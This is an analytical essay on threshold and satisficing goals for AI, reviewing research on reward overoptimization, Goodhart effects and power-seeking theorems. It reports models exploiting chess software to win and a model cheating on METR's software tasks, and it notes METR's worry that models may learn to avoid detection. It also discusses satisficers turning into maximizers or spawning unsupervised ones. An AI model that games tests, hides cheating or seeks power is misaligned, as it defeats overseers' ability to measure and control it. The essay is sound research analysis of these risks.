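Suppose each honest plan does 10 units of good and the gamed plan does 1,000 units of harm.

| Honest plans that pass | Chance of picking the gamed plan | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 9 units of good |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 82 units of harm |
| 0 | certain | 1,000 units of harm |

The honest plans that pass a higher bar would probably be better than the rest, but that may not make up for the extra risk. If the 10 best honest plans did 50 units of good each, the average result would still be about 45 units of harm.

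The last row of the table may be the most relevant to current systems. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers told AI models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. Winning is a bounded target, since nobody can do better than win, but the bound gave no protection because no honest plan would have reached it. A threshold that honest methods can't reach creates a strong incentive to cheat, even if it is modest by the standards of justice.

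The example also assumes that the machine chooses at random and that only one gamed plan exists. Decision rules called quantilizers do choose at random, from the better part of a set of ordinary plans. A machine that took the first passing plan it found might do much worse, since falsifying records is often easier than building clinics. A more inventive machine might also find more ways to cheat. If 1,000 gamed plans passed alongside the 1,000 honest ones, a random choice would pick a gamed plan half the time.

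El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to how demanding a bar can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the measure has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true goal, keeping less than a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of the plans may be counterproductive. By this rule, keeping only the top half or so requires a correlation of 0.9, keeping the top 14 per cent requires 0.99, and keeping the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. Even the lenient bar in the example, which about a tenth of the plans pass, needs a correlation of around 0.995, and few social statistics are that good.

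### Finding the breaking point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies when a measure stops being reliable in best-of-$n$ sampling, a common technique. A language model writes $n$ answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. A larger $n$ means more optimization pressure. In the example with 10,000 plans, a machine that drew 10 different plans at random and kept the highest-scoring one would pick the gamed plan one time in 1,000. If it drew 1,000 plans, it would pick the gamed plan one time in 10.

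Khalaf and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the item most. They define a hacking threshold as the level of pressure beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising. They also state a theorem that, under broad conditions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as pressure increases. If so, a designer could increase the pressure until quality started to fall and be confident that they had found the peak.

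The theorem as stated seems too strong. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answers are good only if they score between 0.5 and 0.7 or above 0.99. A single draw gives a good answer 21 per cent of the time. The best of two draws is good 26 per cent of the time, the best of ten only 12 per cent, and the best of a thousand almost always. Quality therefore rises, falls and rises again as the number of draws grows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar pattern in computations with another type of error, though they caution that the numbers may be unreliable. This is less of a problem for somebody who wants a safe threshold, because the first fall is still a sensible place to stop.

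The more serious difficulty is that a designer can see quality fall only by checking it independently. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* calls choosing a threshold "not particularly challenging in practice" for a given reward model, because GPT-4 or human judges can assess sample answers. That is reasonable for chatbot answers, which take a few seconds to read. But a health policy may take years to affect what people are able to do, and by then the machine will have carried out the plan.

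Maier and colleagues argue that no one can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing how the error behaves, and therefore knowing the true goal precisely. Designers use a proxy because they lack that knowledge. Maier and colleagues think strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimization, either by stopping it early to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

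This is a good reason to want some limit, but it offers little help in choosing one, because nobody can tell how large the safety margin should be without knowing where the measure stops being reliable. The conclusion about defaults is also less certain than the mathematics, which covers only particular families of distributions.

A further problem is that people set capability thresholds for purposes other than keeping AI safe. Citizens and legislatures would decide how much schooling is enough by asking what a life with dignity requires. The threshold they choose may not be below the level at which enrolment figures stop tracking real opportunity, which depends on the quality of the figures and on what plans the machine can devise. Thresholds are minimums, so they will usually be lower than whatever a maximizer would aim for, which gives some protection. But a society with high standards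 and poor statistics could set a threshold that is fair to its citizens but unsafe as a target for a machine.

### Leaving resources unspent

A proxy can also fail by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people care about many attributes, all competing for limited resources, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. The paper proves that if increasing any included attribute always raises the goal's value, and the machine settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

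Suppose the machine has settled on a state in which some attribute that its objective doesn't mention is still above its minimum. The machine could reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective does mention. This would increase its score, so the original state was not optimal.

The result need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which it will be a disaster. Loosely, the total value to people can fall without limit if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one unmentioned attribute can become sufficiently bad.

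Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement into its goal. The squares of the four levels cannot add up to more than 100, so the highest possible total is 20, reached when each level is 5. A system that maximizes revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

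Suppose instead that the machine had thresholds of 4 each for revenue and engagement. Reaching them would use 32 of the 100 units. The other 68 would be enough for about 5.8 each of diversity and well-being, and the total could be 19.7. The machine's goal doesn't include diversity or well-being, but it leaves resources for both.

The same arithmetic applies to a list of capabilities, which will also leave out things that people value. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources, and bringing everyone up to every threshold takes 60. A machine that maximizes capabilities uses all 100, and anything missing from its list gets nothing. A machine that only has to reach the thresholds can leave 40 unused.

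A machine that has met its thresholds still might not leave the 40. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof does not apply to it, because extra resources would no longer raise its score. This removes its reason to take from everything else but doesn't give it a reason to refrain, since its score is the same whether it leaves the 40, wastes it or spends it on something harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell face a similar difficulty. If a machine may destroy any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in its score, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once. To get a more useful result, they assume an "efficient" machine, which never destroys resources without using them toward its goal. A threshold machine would need a comparable assumption or an explicit tie-breaker, such as choosing the adequate plan that changes the rest of the world least.

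They also show that if the machine can keep every unmentioned attribute constant, any rise in its score is a real gain for people, but they add that this is hard to require when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Thresholds would make the requirement easier to meet. If everything outside the list currently uses 40 or less of the budget, the machine can meet the thresholds without touching it. If everything outside the list uses 55, the machine has to cut 15 of that.

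The budget may also be too small to leave anything over. If meeting the thresholds costs 120 and the budget is 100, a machine that minimizes total shortfall spends the entire budget, just as a maximizer would, and takes from the same things left out of its target. Aiming at enough therefore protects the poorest societies least, although they have the most to gain from a machine that reduces shortfalls. Even where the budget is sufficient, a machine that maximizes its expected score may spend some of the remainder to make sure that nobody slips below a threshold.

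Another remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to let people keep revising the goal. They prove that an efficient machine can keep making people better off if its goal contains the attributes that matter most at the time, people update the goal often enough, and the machine changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Nussbaum's open-ended list would suit that arrangement, as long as the machine does not interfere with the revisions.

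### Overoptimization in language models

Researchers have tested the claim about high scores most thoroughly on reward models, which predict how people would judge a language model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimized too hard for a reward model's score. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. When they then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models, the gold-standard score rose at first and later fell.

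For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold-standard score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, so a system that moves twice the best distance loses everything it gained. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then held in a test with up to 60,000.

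Larger reward models and more training data improved gold-standard scores. Making the language model five times larger hardly changed the distance at which quality peaked. This is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a flawed measure sooner, although a larger model does not necessarily search harder.

The experiment also hints at what the errors were like. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold-standard score would have kept rising if the errors had been normally distributed and unrelated to quality. Because the score fell, either the errors had some other distribution or something else was wrong with the measure. Heavy-tailed errors could explain the fall, as could errors that are largest for bad answers.

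Those language models are now very old, but the pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines training methods that don't use a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

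More recent books and surveys treat the problem as unsolved. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that learned to give long, confident answers that were no more helpful, or to repeat rare words that raised the score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that optimizing too hard for an imperfect proxy inevitably reduces true quality, and its remedies include bounding the reward and stopping training early. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the failure empirically important, but its graph is schematic and the evidence it cites is Gao and colleagues' experiment. Agreement among such sources is therefore weaker evidence than a new measurement on current models would be.

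### Holding scores where they are still useful

If a score is informative only up to a point, a developer could train a system to reach that point and go no further. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line in everyday conversations. They rewarded it with two scores. One measured how closely the line's wording matched what a person had said, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they averaged several other measures of the language's quality and variety as a stand-in for true quality.

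They first maximized each score separately. In both cases true quality rose and then fell, and they called the turning point the proxy point. When they considered the two scores together, the best combination differed from the two separate proxy points. A designer who tested each measure by itself would therefore have set the thresholds in the wrong place. Setting thresholds for ten capabilities, many of which affect one another, would presumably be harder.

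Next they compared several ways of using the proxy points in training. The best method kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while holding both scores at their proxy points. A similar method, which required the scores to be at or above those points, did almost as well. Averaged over five training runs, both beat ordinary maximization of a weighted sum of the scores. When the researchers trained three times as long as planned, the best method was also more stable than ordinary maximization.

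They also tested whether the exact position of the thresholds mattered. Lowering them by 10 per cent made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner. When they were raised by 10 per cent, the model pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, and quality again suffered. This supports the view that a threshold helps only if it is set at the right level, and in this experiment the range that worked was fairly narrow.

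Two of the methods that did less well are closer to what people usually mean by a bounded target. One still maximized the combined score but did not allow either score to exceed its proxy point. The researchers attribute its poorer results to unstable training. The other penalized the model for missing the targets in either direction but gave it no reason to stay close to its original behaviour. The researchers attribute its poorer results to the difficulty of choosing how much weight to give each target. So thresholds alone did not produce the improvement. The successful methods combined them with a preference for changing as little as possible, which the machine with 40 left in its budget also needs.

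A threshold written as a minimum does not stop a model from overshooting if something else in its training pushes the score up. The runner-up method required each score to reach its proxy point but set no upper limit, and the intent score kept climbing, which may explain the method's slightly worse result.

Later researchers have used parts of this approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a version of it as a baseline, with a language model as the reward model. The paper repeats the search for the proxy point several times and keeps the most conservative value, which is a practical form of the safety margin that Maier and colleagues recommend. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for secondary objectives but, like SITAlign, puts no ceiling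 on the primary one, so it does not test a bounded target.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least some access to the true measure and further testing in other settings and with more than two scores. Their best method also relied on thresholds they had found by repeatedly checking true quality during earlier training runs. A government can't let a health system fail several times to find out where its statistics stop being reliable.

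Other researchers try to correct the measure instead of limiting how far a system pursues it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to the answers that a competing model selects for their high scores, while still predicting the recorded human judgments accurately. An answer scores well only if the data support it. If this worked reliably, a system could optimize harder before high scores stopped indicating good answers, and the case for a threshold would be weaker. A designer could also combine the two, using a pessimistic measure to give suspicious plans lower scores and a threshold to reduce the system's incentive to search for them.

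## How a capped goal can still produce extreme behaviour

A machine that maximizes a capped goal still has a reason to keep increasing its certainty that everybody has enough, with no obvious point at which to stop. Adding a stopping rule may not solve this, because there are arguments that a capable machine would abandon the rule, or would be dangerous even if it kept it.

### The last fraction of a per cent

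Suppose a machine scores 1 if everybody is above every threshold at the end of the year and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is then the probability of success. An ordinary plan of building clinics, schools and bus routes has a 99 per cent chance of success. A surveillance plan does the same but also watches every household constantly to catch problems early, which raises the chance to 99.9 per cent. A machine that maximizes its expected score will choose the surveillance plan, even though the difference is only 0.009, because nothing in this goal penalizes the surveillance itself.

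People mostly associate this argument with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), a forum post that thanks him, uses the stock example of a machine that makes paperclips. If the machine's score stops rising at some number of paperclips, it will not turn the universe into more of them, but it may "obsessively count the ones it has already". It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so another count always has some value.

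A machine that checks clinic records and household surveys also can't be certain that the thresholds have been met, since any record could be wrong. People have these doubts too, but they usually have other things to do. A nurse checks a dose twice and then goes to the next patient. A machine whose only goal is to meet the thresholds has no other task, so it could keep checking.

The problem gets worse if the thresholds have to hold for a long time. If the chance of keeping everyone above them is 99.9 per cent each year, and the years are independent, the chance of doing so for a century is only about 90 per cent. The machine could then raise that chance by almost ten percentage points by taking further precautions.

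A designer could deduct points for the resources the machine uses. If the penalty is 0.001 points per unit, the machine will use up to nine units to get from 99 to 99.9 per cent. But the penalty restrains only what it covers. Surveillance may use few resources and still damage privacy, so the designer would also have to think of penalising lost privacy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this difficulty, in which a machine sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out.

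Nussbaum's list discourages extreme behaviour better than a target number of paperclips does, because it includes practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment. A machine that abolished elections to protect the food supply would push everyone below the threshold for political participation, and its score would fall to 0. So the goal does limit the means to some extent, because many of the worst ones would themselves cause shortfalls.

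How much protection capability thresholds give depends on how they are measured. If the machine measures political participation by turnout, an election that decides nothing will still meet the threshold if enough people vote. The machine may also do a lot of harm without pushing anyone below a threshold. What people have above the minimum doesn't add to its score, so it would take any amount of that surplus to make it even slightly more certain that everyone meets the minimum.

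### Eighty billion conditions

A 99 per cent chance of complete success is far too optimistic for a goal that covers the whole world. With 8 billion people and ten capabilities, there are 80 billion conditions to meet. Even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, which is far better than any public service achieves, 80,000 would fail on average.

If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is about $e^{-80{,}000}$, which is effectively zero. For a 50% chance of complete success, the machine would need a failure rate of roughly one in 115 billion. Meanwhile, people fall ill, lose their jobs and have children, and every child adds ten new conditions.

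A capped goal gives a machine no point at which to stop if the cap can never be reached. A machine that counts the thresholds reached has a maximum score of about 80 billion (ten capabilities for each of 8 billion people), but it will always score below that, so it has the same reason to keep going as a machine with no cap. The cap does still direct its work towards the remaining shortfalls, which is roughly what a defender of Nussbaum would want from a health ministry. But a health ministry also has a budget and a parliament that can tell it to stop, and a cap on the score provides neither.

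Some of the remaining shortfalls will also be very hard to remove. The list of capabilities includes a life of normal length, and some children have diseases that no one can cure. A machine that minimizes total shortfall could use enormous resources to slightly improve one such child's chances. Some of this effort may be admirable, but the goal sets no limit on it.

Letting the machine stop once, say, 99.9 per cent of the conditions hold would make the target achievable, but it would also permit 80 million failures. The machine would choose where they fall, and it is easiest to leave out the people who are hardest to help, such as those with severe disabilities or those in remote places. If it concentrated the failures, 8 million people could be below all ten thresholds while it reported success. Nussbaum rejects averages for this reason, so a designer who makes the target achievable in this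 way gives up much of what made the list attractive.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Stuart Armstrong argues in a post that stopping rules don't work, although they seem to handle both problems by letting a satisficer accept a 99 per cent chance of success or a world with some failures. In his example, the score is the number of paperclips and the target is an expected score of 9, so the satisficer meets the target when it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten.

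Suppose such an agent can rewrite its own program. For any score $U$, a maximizer will do at least as well as a satisficer in the same position:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

Armstrong argues that one way for a satisficer to reach its target level is to turn itself into a maximizer, unless other agents punish maximizers. This is also the easier way if a detailed plan is hard to find and the program is easy to rewrite. He concludes that unless designers manage to ban every variant of this self-modification, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

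The inequality by itself shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer. If staying as it is would also reach the level, it has no reason to change. A reader of the post, BruceyB, supplied a case where it does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough for her. Her expected score is therefore

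$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9 = 8.5$$

which is below her level. If she turned herself into a maximizer before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 9$$

So Sally would reach the level by rewriting herself but not by remaining a satisficer. The example is contrived, as BruceyB says. Another reader pointed out that Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy in advance, including what to do if she wins the toss. She would then act like a maximizer in this game, but could still choose differently whenever several strategies were good enough.

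A more basic objection is that the example depends on where the cap is applied. Sally counts every paperclip and stops when the expected number is high enough. An agent with a capped goal never counts more than 9, so the tenth paperclip is worth nothing to it.

| What the agent counts | Expected score if it accepts 9 | Expected score if it holds out for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 8.5 | 9 |
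| Paperclips up to 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The agent with the capped goal gains nothing by changing. A goal can cap the expected score, $\min(\mathbb{E}[x], 9)$, or cap the score of each possible outcome before taking the expectation, $\mathbb{E}[\min(x, 9)]$. The difference matters a great deal for capabilities. If the threshold were 10, an agent that caps the expected score would be satisfied with a one in a million chance of giving somebody 20 million units of health, because the expected level is 20, even though the person would almost certainly get nothing. An agent that caps each possible outcome would value that gamble at practically zero.

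Armstrong answers that an agent with a capped goal has no need to become a maximizer because it already is one. This is correct, and it leaves the designer of a threshold machine with two unattractive options. The first is to cap the goal. The machine then resists absurd gambles and has no reason to rewrite itself, but it keeps trying to become more certain that it has reached the cap. The second is to set a level for the expected score. The machine can then stop once it reaches that level, but it may get there by taking a gamble or creating a maximizer.

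Forbidding the machine to rewrite itself would not be enough, because it could build a separate maximizer to do the work. One reader thought this was the more realistic danger, since the maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer reached its target. Armstrong also tried requiring that the expected score never later fall below the target level. He found that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached that level, because its estimate could not fall if no new information arrived. A machine that looks after people's health, for example, would stop reading the health statistics.

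A list of capabilities has many thresholds, and a reader suggested that this might help, because maximizing one thing can ruin the chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that many thresholds reduce to one. If an agent wants $U_1$ to exceed $N_1$ and $U_2$ to exceed $N_2$, it can define

$$U_3 = \min(U_1 - N_1,\ U_2 - N_2)$$

and aim for an expected $U_3$ above zero. $U_3$ is the smallest surplus, so it is above zero only when both thresholds are exceeded.

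The reduction is stricter than Armstrong's wording suggests. For example, if two capabilities each have a threshold of 10, a plan might give an even chance of levels 12 and 9 or of levels 9 and 12. Each capability has an expected level of 10.5, so each passes when judged separately. But one of them is always at 9, so the smallest surplus is always −1. The plan fails under the reduced goal, and Nussbaum would presumably reject it too, because the person is never above both thresholds at once. The reduction still serves Armstrong's purpose, because an agent can treat several thresholds as a single score, and a maximizer of $U_3$ would keep raising the smallest surplus forever.

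The reader answered that it would at least be a less harmful maximizer. The more things a goal includes, the more likely anything left out is tied to one of them, so that the machine can't ruin it without lowering its own score. This is fairly plausible with ten broad capabilities, since it would be hard to keep people healthy, educated and politically active while destroying, say, their languages. But things that people value can also compete with the listed capabilities for land, money or time, and then a longer list is worse for whatever is not on it.

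Armstrong later put less weight on satisficers turning into maximizers and more on their behaviour being undefined. The definition of a satisficer doesn't limit it to the minimum needed to reach its level, though people imagine that it does. If pressing a button is enough, the satisficer could also do something terrible first and then press the button. In 2017 he also returned to the question of which agents would not become maximizers. In the discussion of the original post, a reader describes one candidate, an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Becoming a maximizer would push the expected number past 11, so this agent has a reason to stay as it is.

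An upper limit on how well off each person may be would give the machine a reason to keep people below that limit, which no version of the capability approach supports. The limit would have to apply to something else, such as how much the machine itself brings about.

### Whether satisficers seek power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that even a satisficer that stays a satisficer may tend to acquire power. Turner and others had earlier shown that, in certain simple environments, the best policy for most goals keeps the agent alive and its options open. The 2022 paper extends this result to agents that don't choose the best option.

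The paper uses a simplified version of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer avoids the ghost in four of the six possible orders, because Pac-Man survives in two of the three endings.

A satisficer could instead pick at random among all endings worth at least 3. In two of the six orders death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit both pass, and the satisficer picks each half the time. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the orders favour survival for satisficers too, but by their own figures only one third do, and the rest are tied. Their theorem is still correct, because it ignores ties and no order favours death. Averaged over all six orders, both agents survive two thirds of the time. If the level rises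 from 3 to 6, only the ending worth 10 passes, and the satisficer makes the same choice as the maximizer.

The general result applies to any decision rule that depends only on expected scores. Suppose an agent can reach $n$ times as many outcomes by keeping its power as by giving it up, in a technical sense that requires the larger set to contain $n$ copies of the smaller. Take any goal and consider every version of it made by swapping which outcomes get which scores. Leaving out ties, the versions that favour keeping power outnumber those that favour giving it up by at least $n$ to one.

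This argument relies on counting possible goals, but designers don't choose goals at random. Most relabelled versions of a capability list would be absurd. In one, for example, starvation might score as high as health does in the original. If designers could reliably give a machine the goal they intended, the proportion of absurd goals that favour power would not matter much. The count matters more if designers have little control over which goal a trained system ends up with.

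The result also assumes that the satisficer chooses among outcomes and can bring about whichever it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination. Most destinations require the driver to keep the car on the road, whereas turning the steering wheel at random soon puts it in a ditch. The result would not cover a machine that picked at random among ordinary, modest actions. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI, and that they don't yet see how to apply their main theorem to some more realistic settings, where the agent sees only part of a world with infinitely many states.

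The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines several such theorems, including this one, and argues that they fail to establish the kind of power-seeking that arguments for an existential threat from AI require.

For threshold goals, the certainty argument is a more direct reason to expect power-seeking than any count of how many possible goals would lead to it. Money, computers and political influence would help a machine that has to keep billions of people above their thresholds. A satisficer that already expects to reach its level lacks this reason to seek power, although its rule does not require it to decline power either.

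### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They call a goal consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent produced them. A capped goal based on people's capability levels fits that description.

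In the model, the designer has true preferences $r^*$ over outcomes, and the agent maximizes a proxy $\hat{r}$ with full knowledge of how the world works. The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a highly capable agent maximizes a goal unrelated to the designer's preferences. This value is much lower, because such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A catastrophe is any expected result below a safety level $V^\dagger$ set between the two baselines.

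Their Theorem 1 says that, to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true preferences:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar{V} + \tfrac{\bar{\sigma}}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the information in bits. $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the average and standard deviation of the result when the agent maximizes an unrelated goal. $D$ measures how different two coins are when they are weighted by the two numbers in the brackets, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. $p$ is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome it tries for.

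The factor $1/p$ is there because any single good outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to include many. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the goal needs to contain something like a million alternatives.

Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2 = 0.01$, then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. With $p$ at one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. With $p$ at one in a trillion, it needs at least about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. In their example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the goal might need millions or billions of alternatives.

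The theorem appears to cover threshold goals, since it allows the proxy to give several outcomes the same score. A capped goal creates many such ties, because every world in which everyone has enough gets the top score. The theorem then depends on how the agent breaks these ties. Marklund and colleagues assume that it picks whichever tied outcome comes first in a fixed list. The list doesn't reflect what people value, so the agent in effect steers the world towards an arbitrary state that meets the threshold.

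In an extreme case, the goal is so easy that every outcome satisfies it. The agent in the model still picks the first attainable outcome on its list and brings it about, with results as bad as if it were maximizing an unrelated goal. A machine that broke ties in favour of doing nothing would be harmless. So the theorem shows that a cap alone is no protection, but it doesn't cover a capped goal combined with a preference for leaving things as they are.

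The argument is weaker still because Theorem 1 assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A list of capabilities makes sense only if that assumption is false. Worlds where people have food and are safe from violence are generally better than worlds where they aren't, whatever the other details, so a short description can cover a vast number of worlds.

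Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 allows some generalization. It divides outcomes into groups whose members all have the same true value, with values independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but $p$ is now the chance of reaching a group, which can be much higher than the chance of reaching any single member. They argue that generalization is still unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

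That is an extreme case, as they say. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in 1,000. If either all or none of them are attainable, $1/p$ remains 1,000. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and $1/p$ drops to 1.6. For something like adequate nutrition, which people can reach through many crops, trade routes and kinds of aid, the truth is probably far from the first, pessimistic case. But a machine could satisfy a short list in ways that the people who wrote it never considered, and the assumption that value is constant within a group rules those out. The theorem is more useful as a warning about vague goals than as an estimate of how long a capability list would have to be.

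Marklund and colleagues call the paper's more hopeful result Goldilocks' Law. They consider an agent that starts from the policies that look best in complete ignorance and is penalized for departing from an even choice among them. The agent then maximizes softly, much as Heitzig and Potham's system does, choosing each policy with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the policy's expected proxy score and $\lambda$ represents optimization pressure.

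However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure together beat the best ignorant policy. The only requirement is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Like Gao and colleagues' curves for language models, this implies that moderate optimization of a flawed goal can do good where extreme optimization does harm. But the proof shows only that a suitable $\lambda$ exists, not how to find one. The restraint comes from limiting how hard the agent optimizes, and it would work whether or not the goal had a cap. Marklund and colleagues add that such limits reduce how useful the system can be, and suggest that continually updating the goal might avoid this.

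### Pass marks in practice

Pass/fail tests are bounded targets, like the chess games that some models cheated to win. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had trouble with such tests when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

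METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
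| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Taken at face value, they give the model a time horizon more than 20 times as long when evaluators accept every pass as when they check how the model passed. Capping the score did not protect against this, because the model could pass some tasks by cheating.

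METR did not compare pass/fail tasks with open-ended scores, so its result doesn't show whether thresholds make cheating more or less common. METR also believes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. But the need to check how each task was passed carries over to other targets. For a health programme, this would mean checking how the vaccination figure rose to the required level, as well as whether it did. METR also warns that if future models show far fewer of these behaviours, that could be because they have learned to avoid detection.

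Language models sometimes also keep searching when they already have enough. *SimulCost* (2026) tested them on choosing settings for physics simulations. Each attempt used computing time, and the aim was a converged result, meaning one that finer settings would barely change. Experts who read the models' reasoning found several recurring mistakes. Some models reached an adequate result early but kept looking for the optimal one, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the total computing time. Others chose settings far finer than convergence required, much like the machine that uses a lot of resources to gain the last fraction of a per cent. The experts also found the opposite mistake, where a model stopped as soon as the result converged and overlooked signs that something was wrong. So the models were bad at judging what was enough, not just prone to searching too much.

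*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested bounded goals more directly by placing language models in very simple simulated environments that lasted for many steps. Some tasks involved homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target level, as a body does with its temperature. Others involved keeping several quantities near their targets at once, using a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balancing several goals that each had diminishing returns. The models received clear feedback about each objective.

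The models often behaved well for many steps and clearly understood the task. They then drifted into ignoring the targets and increasing a quantity without limit, or into pursuing one objective and neglecting the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures consistently resembled runaway maximizing, so the models had not merely lost track or become incoherent.

The first version of the study tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten trials of 100 steps for each task, so it gives little evidence of how often current systems would fail in this way. But the failures do point to a gap in the mathematical arguments of Armstrong, Turner and Marklund, which all assume that an agent has the goal or rule its designer wrote down. These models had bounded targets in their instructions and did not keep to them, and tasks with several objectives were among those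 that caused trouble. A machine responsible for ten capabilities would have to track many more quantities, for far longer than 100 steps.

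## Decision rules that stop at enough

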